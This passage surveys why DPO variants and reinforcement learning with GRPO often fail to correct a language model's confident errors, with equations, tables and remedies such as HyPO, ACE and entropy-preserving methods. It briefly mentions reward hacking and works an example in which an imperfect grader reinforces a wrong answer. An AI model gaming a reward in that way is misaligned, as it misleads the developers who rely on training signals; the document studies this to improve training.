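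Mouiche and Bahi (2026) got a less encouraging result in a follow-up, *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They found that DPO on Pythia-410M lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.4, while the log-probability of the model's top choices rose by 5.9. Fine-tuning on the rejected answers first didn't help, and the log-probability of preferred answers then fell by 12.2. Both papers' findings could be right, because Ren and Sutherland judged the remedy by win rates, which measure the quality of the answers, while Mouiche and Bahi measured the answers' probabilities.

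Mouiche and Bahi instead reduce the penalty on a rejected answer when it has become unlikely. In one version, the penalty stays near full strength while the answer's average probability per token is well above 0.1, and drops to less than 1 percent of that strength as the average approaches zero. The log-probability of preferred answers then rose by 1.2. This rule is well suited to correcting confident errors, because it barely changes the penalty on a likely wrong answer and removes penalties that would mainly strengthen the model's most likely answer.

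The squeezing effect may also matter in reinforcement learning. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it limits what models discover during GRPO. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained this way, the share of competition problems it could solve within 128 attempts did not rise steadily with more training. Squeezing could cause that, but the comparison doesn't separate it from other possible causes. A policy gradient penalizes an answer only when the model samples it, so the average effect of the penalty shrinks with the answer's probability. A fixed preference dataset has no such safeguard, since it contains the rejected answer however rarely the model would give it.

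### How DPO weights a pair

For a pair of answers, let *g* be the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability divided by the preferred answer's. For the one-word answers "Sydney" and "Canberra", this is the logit gap. Let *c* be the same quantity in the reference model. The DPO loss is then

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(c-g)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

and the strength of the update is β times a weight

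$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(c-g)\big)$$

The loss depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, *c* − *g*, and not on *g* alone. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so this difference is initially zero for every pair, as *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out. Each pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, whether the reference model ranks it correctly, narrowly gets it wrong or is almost certain of the rejected answer.

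Saturation doesn't weaken this signal, because DPO acts on the difference between two log-probabilities. In the two-answer model, the gap closes at a speed of 2β*w*, with no factor of *p*. But the weight falls as the model moves in the right direction, even if it still strongly prefers the wrong answer. The time needed to make the two answers equally likely is

$$T = \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(c+\frac{e^{\beta c}-1}{\beta}\right)$$

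The table uses β = 0.1, for which the loss starts at 0.69.

| Initial log-ratio *c* | Loss when the answers are level | Weight when they are level | Time until they are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 136 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 419 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 7,621 |

All these times include a constant factor from the small β, which a higher learning rate could offset, so their growth with *c* is more informative. At a log-ratio of 10, DPO is much faster than expected reward and corrects the Sydney error without serious difficulty. At a log-ratio of 50, the weight falls almost to zero long before the ranking changes.

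The second column comes from a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. This happens only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −ln σ(β*c*). The average loss can therefore drop a long way while the model still ranks many pairs wrongly.

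Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For Pythia-2.8B, they followed 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. It corrected many more pairs only after it had begun to overfit.

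Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can make correction virtually impossible. The table doesn't support so strong a claim, since DPO keeps about half its initial weight at a log-ratio of 10. Two other factors probably account for much of the result. First, the log-ratio compares whole answers, so it accumulates over every token. If two equally good answers differ in length by 50 tokens and each token has a log-probability of −1, the log-ratio is already 50. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to flip were much longer. Second, every pair starts with the same weight, so DPO doesn't concentrate on the pairs that need the largest change. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment it moved the log-ratio by 14.5 on average, which would flip a pair that started at 10 but leave one that started at 50 far from correct.

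Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the early loss of weight "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1 and the log-ratio has fallen from 3 to 1, so the model still prefers the wrong answer, but the weight is down to 0.12. With β = 0.1, the weight at the same point would be 0.45, so the problem is serious only when the initial log-ratio is large compared with 1/β. They also found that misranked pairs are very common. Even a reference model that had already been through another form of preference training misranked about 45 percent of the pairs in a standard dataset.

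### Errors that survive perfect training

So far the reference model has only slowed the correction. It can also prevent it, because RLHF balances the reward against the cost of moving away from the reference model, and the best balance may leave the wrong answer on top. If training maximizes this objective exactly, the resulting policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

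The reference model's probabilities remain as a factor in the result. A reward of 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney multiplies the odds of Canberra over Sydney by e^(1/β), which lowers the gap by 1/β. With β = 0.1, the gap falls by 10, which is just enough to close it for the Sydney model. Even if trained perfectly on a checker that always gives the right score, that model would still answer Sydney half the time.

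Chen and colleagues express the same limit in terms of human judgments. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the share of raters who prefer an answer depends on the difference in reward between the two answers. If a share α of raters prefers the right answer, perfect training lowers the log-ratio by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

| Raters who prefer the right answer | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
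|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 110 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 220 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 460 | 46 | 9.2 |

With 90 percent agreement and β = 0.1, the log-ratio falls by 22, which turns a gap of 10 in favor of the wrong answer into a lead of 12 for the right one. If the initial gap were more than 22, the wrong answer would stay ahead. The level of agreement matters a great deal because raters may share the model's misconception. If only 60 percent of raters know that the capital is Canberra, perfect training with β = 0.1 lowers the Sydney model's probability of answering "Sydney" only from 99.995 percent to 99.7 percent.

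The same limit applies when the model can word its answer in many ways. If every reply that names Sydney earns one reward and every reply that names Canberra earns another, the formula applies to the total probability of each group. An error spread over millions of different sentences is therefore as hard to correct as one that always appears in the same sentence.

The limit is easiest to apply to RLHF with a fixed reward model. DPO has the same optimum if its data reflect the true share of raters who prefer each response, but most datasets have only one judgment per pair. A single judgment is equivalent to unanimous agreement, for which the formula gives an infinite shift. Trained on that pair alone, DPO therefore has no finite stopping point and can eventually flip any ranking. In practice, the size of the shift depends on when training ends and on what the model learns from other pairs.

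The optimum also explains little of what Chen and colleagues observed in released models. Using a dataset with several raters per pair, they calculated what share of pairs each model would rank correctly after perfect training, for a range of β values. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a chat model trained with DPO, the median was 99 percent. The model actually ranked 42 percent correctly, or 54 percent after adjusting for length. Nearly all of that shortfall must come from something other than the reference model's effect on the optimum, such as stopping training early or failing to generalize.

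### Whether users would notice

A model can rank a preference pair badly wrong without users noticing, because they see only the answers it writes. It might give the preferred answer a probability of e^(−150) and the rejected one e^(−120) and never produce either, so correcting the ranking might improve nothing. Chen and colleagues accept this and don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the share of answers that a judge preferred rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions once the weights had changed a lot.

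That is a good reason not to treat the 10 percent figure as a measure of how many bad behaviors survive DPO, but it is a weaker reason when the behavior is a confident error. If the model gives the rejected answer almost every time, the ranking decides what users see, and the Sydney model will name Sydney until its ranking of the pair reverses. The published figure counts such pairs together with pairs of texts that the model would never write.

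The source of the answers in a preference pair matters. If people or other models produced both, the rejected answer may already be unlikely, and penalizing it risks squeezing, which shifts probability toward the answer the model already favors. If the model being trained generated both, the penalty falls on an answer it actually produces, but a model that confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital will almost never generate "Canberra" as the better answer. The most useful pair for a confident error combines the model's own wrong answer with a right answer from the developer. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answer alone would still reverse the error more quickly.

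### Discounting or emphasizing misranked pairs

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from DPO's failure to flip pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FocalPO* that a model learns little from pairs it gets badly wrong, so training should give those pairs less weight. They adapt a loss from image recognition, multiplying the DPO loss by *P*^γ, where *P* = σ(β(*c* − *g*)) and γ is 0.05. Yuan and colleagues take the opposite approach in HyPO. When the reference model prefers the rejected answer, HyPO replaces *c* with zero, so the weight depends only on the model's current preference.

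The table shows the weight each method gives to a pair with an initial log-ratio of 50, at β = 0.1, as training corrects it.

| Method | At the start (*g* = 50) | Halfway (*g* = 25) | When the answers are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| FocalPO | 0.47 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| HyPO | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

FocalPO barely differs from DPO here, because it also measures a pair by how far the model has moved from the reference model. Its weight is much lower than DPO's only for pairs on which the model has moved away from the label during training. If β(*c* − *g*) reaches −5, for example, FocalPO's weight is 0.58 and DPO's is 0.99. Liu and colleagues present FocalPO as a response to Chen and colleagues, but the two papers define a misranked pair differently. Chen and colleagues compare the raw probabilities of the two answers. By that definition, a confident error can be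 badly misranked and still get an ordinary weight from FocalPO.

HyPO does respond to the raw probabilities. In the two-answer model, it closes a gap of 10 in 82 units of time, compared with 136 for DPO, and a gap of 50 in 300 units, compared with 7,621 for DPO. As with cross-entropy, the time it needs grows roughly in proportion to the gap. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B with all other settings the same, HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs ranked correctly from 55.9 to 60.4 percent, which still left about two in five misranked.

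Both methods beat DPO on general measures of answer quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, Liu and colleagues report that FocalPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 48.2 to 54.7 percent. They also tried a factor that favors misranked pairs, and it did worse than plain DPO. But this factor was much stronger than FocalPO's. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05, it cut the weight of a pair at β(*c* − *g*) = 2 by 77 percent, while FocalPO cuts the weight of a pair at −2 by only 20 percent. The worse result may reflect how much information the stronger factor discarded.

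Yuan and colleagues compared all three methods. Averaged over the four AlpacaEval scores they report for Llama-3 models, DPO reached 32.1 percent, FocalPO 35.3 and HyPO 41.0. But this version of HyPO also had a better reference model and an extra margin that each pair had to exceed. Without those additions it averaged 36.8, so with the change to the weighting alone, HyPO scored 4.7 points higher than DPO and only 1.5 higher than FocalPO.

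The case for discounting is stronger when some of the labels are wrong. If an annotator has marked Sydney as the better answer and the model correctly prefers Canberra, HyPO will push the model hard toward Sydney, a risk that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes a method that estimates how reliable each label is. It first trains with DPO, then gives full weight to pairs on which the model has moved toward the label and discounts or even reverses those on which it has moved strongly the other way. Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with about 20,000 preference pairs. When they deliberately flipped 30 percent of the labels, ordinary DPO won 34.5 percent of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, while the new method won 55.1 percent.

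The method achieved this even though it did not identify the bad labels very well. It discounted about 30 percent of the pairs with flipped labels and 11 to 13 percent of those with correct ones, so at least half of the pairs it discounted were labeled correctly. Luo and colleagues prove that some error is unavoidable. If flipped and correct labels are equally common and 90 percent of raters would choose the right answer, any method that uses a single judgment to decide whether a label is flipped will be wrong at least 10 percent of the time. More judgments on the same pair, or an independent check of the facts, would help a developer decide whether the label or the model is wrong.

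These comparisons don't show which approach better corrects confident errors, because they measure general answer quality or the ranking of ordinary preference pairs. The models are also small. Yuan and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues' test, published in October 2026, used 1.5 billion. A direct test would take wrong answers that a current model gives almost every time, pair each with a verified correction, and measure how often the model still gives the wrong answer after training with each method.

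## How reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its errors

Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident as it trains, in its mistakes as well as its right answers. Researchers usually track this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and near zero when one token has almost all of it. Entropy often drops sharply early in reinforcement learning and stays low, a pattern known as entropy collapse.

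Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and coding problems with checkable answers. They used no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Over runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps accounted on average for 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in test scores. A simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

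$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *R* is the test score, *H* is the entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The score can't rise above *b* − *a*, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. A model that starts with an entropy of 0.5 has made 84 percent of its possible gain by the time its entropy falls to 0.1. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

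Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that a model can improve without giving up variety, although the curve suggests otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy stayed close to that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues' curve therefore describes training without intervention, which is all they claim for it. They also point out that other models and training data have shown different patterns.

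### When a training step lowers entropy

The entropy of a set of answers is −Σπ ln π, where π is each answer's probability. Suppose a training step changes each answer's logit by a small amount Δz. The logarithm of an answer's probability then changes by its own Δz minus the average Δz, weighted by probability. Substituting this into the entropy formula leaves

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}(\ln \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a)$$

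so entropy falls when the answers that are already likely are also the ones whose logits rise. Under policy gradient, an answer's logit changes by the learning rate η times its probability times its advantage, which gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln \pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a)$$

If a model answers Canberra 90 percent of the time and Sydney 10 percent, and only Canberra earns a reward, the covariance is 0.036 and entropy falls. If it instead answers Sydney 90 percent of the time and Canberra 10 percent, the covariance is −0.036 and entropy rises at the same rate. Correcting a confident error therefore raises entropy until the two answers are equally likely, then lowers it.

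Cui and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's most probable answers were usually right, and lower on hard ones. Much of the fall in entropy is therefore harmless, since it comes from the model becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from step to step. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and they trained with a version of Adam. The rule seems to predict the overall trend better than individual steps.

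### How a wrong answer can gain

If an accurate checker gives every wrong answer a reward of 0, the most probable wrong answer always loses probability in a model whose logits can change independently and that is trained with the exact gradient. That answer can gain probability only if at least one of these conditions does not hold.

Even occasional grading mistakes can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that both hand-designed rewards and reward models tend to be open to reward hacking. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers Sydney 90 percent of the time, Melbourne 9 percent and Canberra 1 percent. The grader always accepts Canberra, always rejects Melbourne and sometimes accepts Sydney. Sydney scores above average if the grader accepts it more than one time in ten, because Canberra makes up one in ten of the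 other answers. If the grader accepts one Sydney answer in five, Sydney's logit rises slightly faster than Canberra's. It takes fewer grading mistakes to reinforce the wrong answer when the right one is rarer.

A correct final answer can also follow from a false step. Asked whether Australia's capital is in Victoria, a model might reason that the capital is Sydney, that Sydney is in New South Wales, and that the answer is therefore no. The checker grades only the final answer, so it gives a reward of 1. Because GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a rollout, the update also makes the false claim that Sydney is the capital more likely.

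A wrong answer can also gain from its resemblance to right ones. When answers share weights, an update that favors one answer changes the others too. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies models trained to act as agents, gives the rate of change for each answer *i* in a group:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(y_i) = \eta\sum_j A_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

Here *g* is the direction of weight change that makes an answer more likely, and ⟨*g_i*, *g_j*⟩ measures how far two answers' directions agree. Suppose four of eight answers are right, with advantages of +1, and four are wrong, with advantages of −1. Suppose also that a wrong answer's agreement is 1 with itself, 0.5 with each right answer and 0.2 with each of the other wrong ones. Weighted by advantage, these agreements sum to 2 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the wrong answer becomes more likely even though training penalizes it. The same formula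 can also make right answers less likely, and the paper gives conditions under which the penalized answers lower the probability of every answer in the group.

This shows that a reply containing an error can become more likely, but the error itself may not. A reply that describes Australian government correctly and gets only the city wrong, saying "Sydney", shares most of its tokens with the rewarded replies. Those shared tokens may raise the reply's total probability even as "Sydney" becomes less likely.

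Measurements from real training are similarly ambiguous. Jin and colleagues compared the average probability per token of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After GRPO, both averages were higher and closer together. The increase was larger when the researchers pushed entropy down and smaller when they pushed it up. But each model was scored on its own responses, and a model with a narrower distribution generates text that it assigns higher probability to, whether or not it has become more confident in any particular mistake.

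### Whether training loses right answers

A model can also become more confident in an error because it stops producing the right answer. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, it succeeds within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30 to 90 percent and lowers it on another from 2 to 0.01 percent. The average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves the second only 2.5 percent of the time. If the model's wrong answers to the second problem all agree, it has become more confident in its error, as the logit gap between the wrong answer and the right one has grown from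 3.9 to 9.2. Reinforcement learning also now has almost no chance to correct the error, because the share of 16-answer groups that contain a right answer has dropped from 28 to 0.16 percent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found losses of this kind across math, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the share that a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning than before.

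*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. When its tests required both the reasoning and the answer to be right, the trained models did better than the original models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. Of 25 grade-school problems that the original model solved less than 5 percent of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems, though, so guessing may explain more of the gap elsewhere.

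The size of the loss also varies with the model and the test. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that some researchers think the pattern appears only in fields where the original model was already well trained, though it concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve and seldom expand it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on math. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that rare right answers often survive.

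Cai and colleagues raised that share by 9.8 points with a different procedure. In each of three rounds, they found the problems the model rarely or never solved, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed GRPO. This fits the earlier evidence that a short supervised stage can make right answers common enough for rewards to reinforce.

### Penalizing the errors that training has strengthened

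Xu and colleagues tried to stop reinforcement learning from building up errors in the first place. They measure how much confidence the model has gained in a rollout since training began:

$$c = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems and measured *c* for its wrong rollouts. As training went on, the distribution of *c* developed a long right tail, because a substantial fraction of the wrong answers had become much more probable than under the reference model. They argue that these overconfident errors take probability away from other lines of reasoning.

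Some of that tail would appear even if training worked perfectly well. When the rollouts come from the trained model, the average of *c* over the wrong answers to one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{wrong}] = \ln\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{wrong})} + D$$

where *D* is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over wrong answers and is never negative. If the error rate falls from 37 to 27 percent, the first term is −0.32. A *D* above 0.32 then makes the average positive, although the model is wrong less often. In a 500-token solution, that takes an average shift of less than 0.001 per token. A longer tail therefore shows that the model has come to prefer certain wrong texts, but it can't show that any mistake has become more common.

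Their remedy, the asymmetric confidence-aware error penalty (ACE), leaves the advantages of right answers alone and enlarges the negative advantages of wrong ones:

$$A' = A\,\big(1 + \alpha \ln(1 + e^{c})\big)$$

With α = 1, which worked best, the penalty is 1.05 times its usual size at *c* = −3, 1.69 times at *c* = 0 and 3.13 times at *c* = 2. The researchers added ACE to GRPO and to DAPO and tested three models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME 2025. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 32 attempts.

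| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ACE | DAPO | DAPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 19.6 | 29.8 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
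| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

After GRPO, each model could no longer solve some of the MATH-500 problems it could solve before. ACE recovered all of this loss for the two Qwen models and part of it for Llama. Its gains over GRPO, 2.2 to 3.0 points, are larger than the variation between the five training runs. Success on the first attempt also rose, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The AIME gains are much weaker evidence, because the test has only 30 problems and each gain is less than one problem. The AIME results also complicate the claim about narrowing, since both Qwen models solved more problems within 32 attempts after plain GRPO than before it.

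ACE reduced both the share of wrong rollouts with a positive *c* and their average *c*, compared with GRPO at the same stage of training. Entropy also fell more slowly over the first 20 steps. It is less clear that targeting overconfident errors produced the better scores, because Xu and colleagues divided *c* by the length of the rollout in their experiments. A 500-token error that has become 22,000 times as likely has a *c* of 10, or 0.02 after the division. Its penalty is then 1.70 times the usual size, compared with 1.69 for an error whose likelihood hasn't changed, so at that length ACE increases the penalty for wrong rollouts almost uniformly.

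A variant that changes the penalty only when *c* is positive solved 93.1 percent of MATH-500 within 32 attempts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 94.3 percent for ACE and 91.3 percent for GRPO. Targeting may explain some of ACE's improvement over GRPO, and the general increase in penalties may explain the rest. Multiplying every penalty by 1.7 would be a simple test of this.

ACE would help the Sydney model very little. It multiplies the advantage, which is zero when every answer in a group is wrong, as is the case in nearly all of that model's groups. Even in a group that contains a right answer, tripling the penalty would barely change Sydney's logit.

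It also measures how far an answer's probability has risen above the reference model's, which is the wrong kind of confidence for errors learned in pretraining. A one-word answer that starts at 90 percent can't gain more than 0.105 in *c*, however entrenched it becomes, so its penalty never exceeds 1.75 times the usual size. An answer that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand is still rare, but its penalty is 7.9 times the usual size. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a well-calibrated reference model and suggest comparing with recent checkpoints instead. That would hide errors the model picked up early in the same run as well as those from pretraining. ACE is better suited to keeping a hesitant error from becoming a confident one, as long as some groups still contain right answers.

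### What other remedies preserve

Other remedies act on entropy directly. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and it stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 20 percent higher than when the model sampled it. A token at 1 percent can therefore reach only about 1.2 percent before reinforcement stops, while a token at 90 percent can never reach the limit. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 percent and leaves the lower limit unchanged, which lets rare tokens in successful answers gain slightly more probability.

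Cui and colleagues instead restrain the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. At the start of training on Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution was 0.003, but the top 0.02 percent of tokens averaged 5.65. Their Clip-Cov method removes a small random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, while their KL-Cov method penalizes changes in the probability of the tokens with the highest covariance. On seven math benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B from 45.8 to 52.2, compared with 47.2 for DAPO's clipping. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points.

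In the same experiments, small ordinary entropy bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and the one that kept entropy steady didn't improve the scores. A KL penalty toward the original model also steadied entropy but made the scores worse. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus avoids some of these problems because it switches off when entropy is high enough.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on math. The table shows average scores on five math benchmarks and the share of IFEval's instruction-following prompts that the model got right at least once in 64 attempts.

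| Method | Final entropy | Math, one attempt | Math, 64 attempts | Instructions, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 80.5 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| DAPO's clipping | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.8 |
| Smaller weight on rewarded tokens | 0.19 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 66.1 |

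All five remedies kept entropy well above GRPO's and solved more math problems within 64 attempts. They barely changed the score on one attempt, whereas Cui and colleagues report a large gain for their biggest model. The differences in the 64-attempt column are also small in absolute terms, since one extra AIME problem adds 0.7 points to the average.

Outside math, every trained model could follow fewer of the instructions within 64 attempts than the original could, and the drop was slightly larger with the remedies than with GRPO alone. The trained models were more reliable on a single attempt, following instructions about 30 percent of the time compared with 23 percent before training. High entropy on math problems evidently doesn't preserve the range of things a model can do elsewhere.

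Jin and colleagues based their method, in the last row of the table, on a test of which tokens cause the collapse. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or above brought entropy down to 0.015, while training only on those with advantages of zero or below left it at 0.88. Penalties tend to spread probability out because they mostly fall on likely tokens, which the model samples most often. This is evidence against Huo and colleagues' proposal that the squeezing effect is the main cause of entropy collapse, although squeezing may still occur when the model happens to sample a rare wrong answer.

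Some ways of adding variety would work poorly for correcting behavior. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) increases the advantage of tokens the model is uncertain about, but when Jin and colleagues tried it, entropy fell as low as under plain GRPO. Huo and colleagues alternate reinforcement learning with a stage in which the model imitates its own less likely rollouts, including wrong ones. On one competition benchmark, this raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved within 128 attempts by 10 points, to 63 percent. In safety training, the same stage could teach the model to repeat outputs that developers want to remove.

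These remedies have been tested on math, code and instruction following, the last being the closest to a test of general behavior, but not on unwanted behavior. Their usefulness against unwanted behavior would probably depend on how common it is. If a model flatters its users almost every time, preserving the rare honest replies gives later training something to reward. But if a model already refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, the refusal is the kind of likely, rewarded output that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov hold back, so the remaining 1 percent of harmful replies could take longer to disappear.

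## Losses that discount or emphasize hard examples

Developers can change the loss so that examples the model gets badly wrong count for less, or for more. Like entropy-weighted fine-tuning, a loss that depends only on the model's probabilities can't distinguish a wrong model from a wrong label. Cross-entropy is 10 when the label is "Canberra" and the model favors Sydney by 10 logits. It is also 10 when the model favors Canberra by 10 logits and an annotator has mistakenly labeled the question "Sydney".

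Choosing whether to discount or emphasize hard examples therefore means guessing whether wrong labels or confident model errors are more common. Suppose 5 percent of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the model is confidently wrong on 1 percent of the questions. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, about 84 percent of the cases where the model confidently disagrees with the label come from bad labels, and discounting those cases mostly helps. If the two rates are swapped, about 84 percent come from the model's errors. Safety data should be closer to the second case, because developers choose prompts on which the model misbehaves.

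### Discounting unlikely labels

Researchers have designed losses that limit the influence of label noise (wrong labels in training data). Mean absolute error (MAE) sums the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the label and 0 for every other answer. With a softmax output, this sum is 2 − 2*p*, where *p* is the label's probability.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, explain why mean absolute error (MAE) tolerates random mislabeling. The MAE summed over every possible label is the same whatever the model predicts. Labels drawn at random therefore add a constant to the average loss and don't change which model minimizes it. Cross-entropy doesn't tolerate mislabeling in this way, because its loss on a single bad label has no upper limit.

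The protection makes training slow. Minimizing MAE is the same as maximizing expected reward, apart from a factor of 2, so its gradient also shrinks in proportion to *p*. Zhang and Sabuncu trained image classifiers with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. MAE reached a best accuracy of 38.3 percent in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9 percent after seven passes.

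They proposed a compromise, generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla L_q = p^q\,\nabla(-\ln p)$$

As *q* approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at *q* = 1 it is 1 − *p*. The factor *p^q* reduces the influence of unlikely labels, but less severely than MAE does. In the two-answer model, the time needed to close a gap is

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^g (1+e^{-u})(1+e^{u})^q\,du$$

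With *q* = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most experiments, closing a gap of 10 takes about 785 units of time, compared with 5.5 for cross-entropy.

They also tested a truncated version that ignores any label to which the network assigns a probability below 0.5. In the two-answer model, this version would never correct an error, because the right answer's probability stays below 0.5 while the wrong answer is more probable. They reduced this problem by training on all the data for the first 40 or 80 passes, so the networks had learned to make predictions before truncation began.

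The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test pictures after training with 40 percent label noise. In the random case, each wrong label could be any category. In the systematic case, the researchers swapped labels between similar categories, such as cats and dogs.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | MAE | GCE | Truncated GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
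| CIFAR-100, random | 48.2 | 9.0 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, systematic | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 | 82.3 |

GCE helped a great deal with random label noise, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than cross-entropy when the label errors were systematic. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the networks had become confident in the wrong labels, which would defeat a loss that discounts labels to which the network assigns low probability. Popular misconceptions are also systematic, so a language model that has learned one from its pretraining data presents the same problem.

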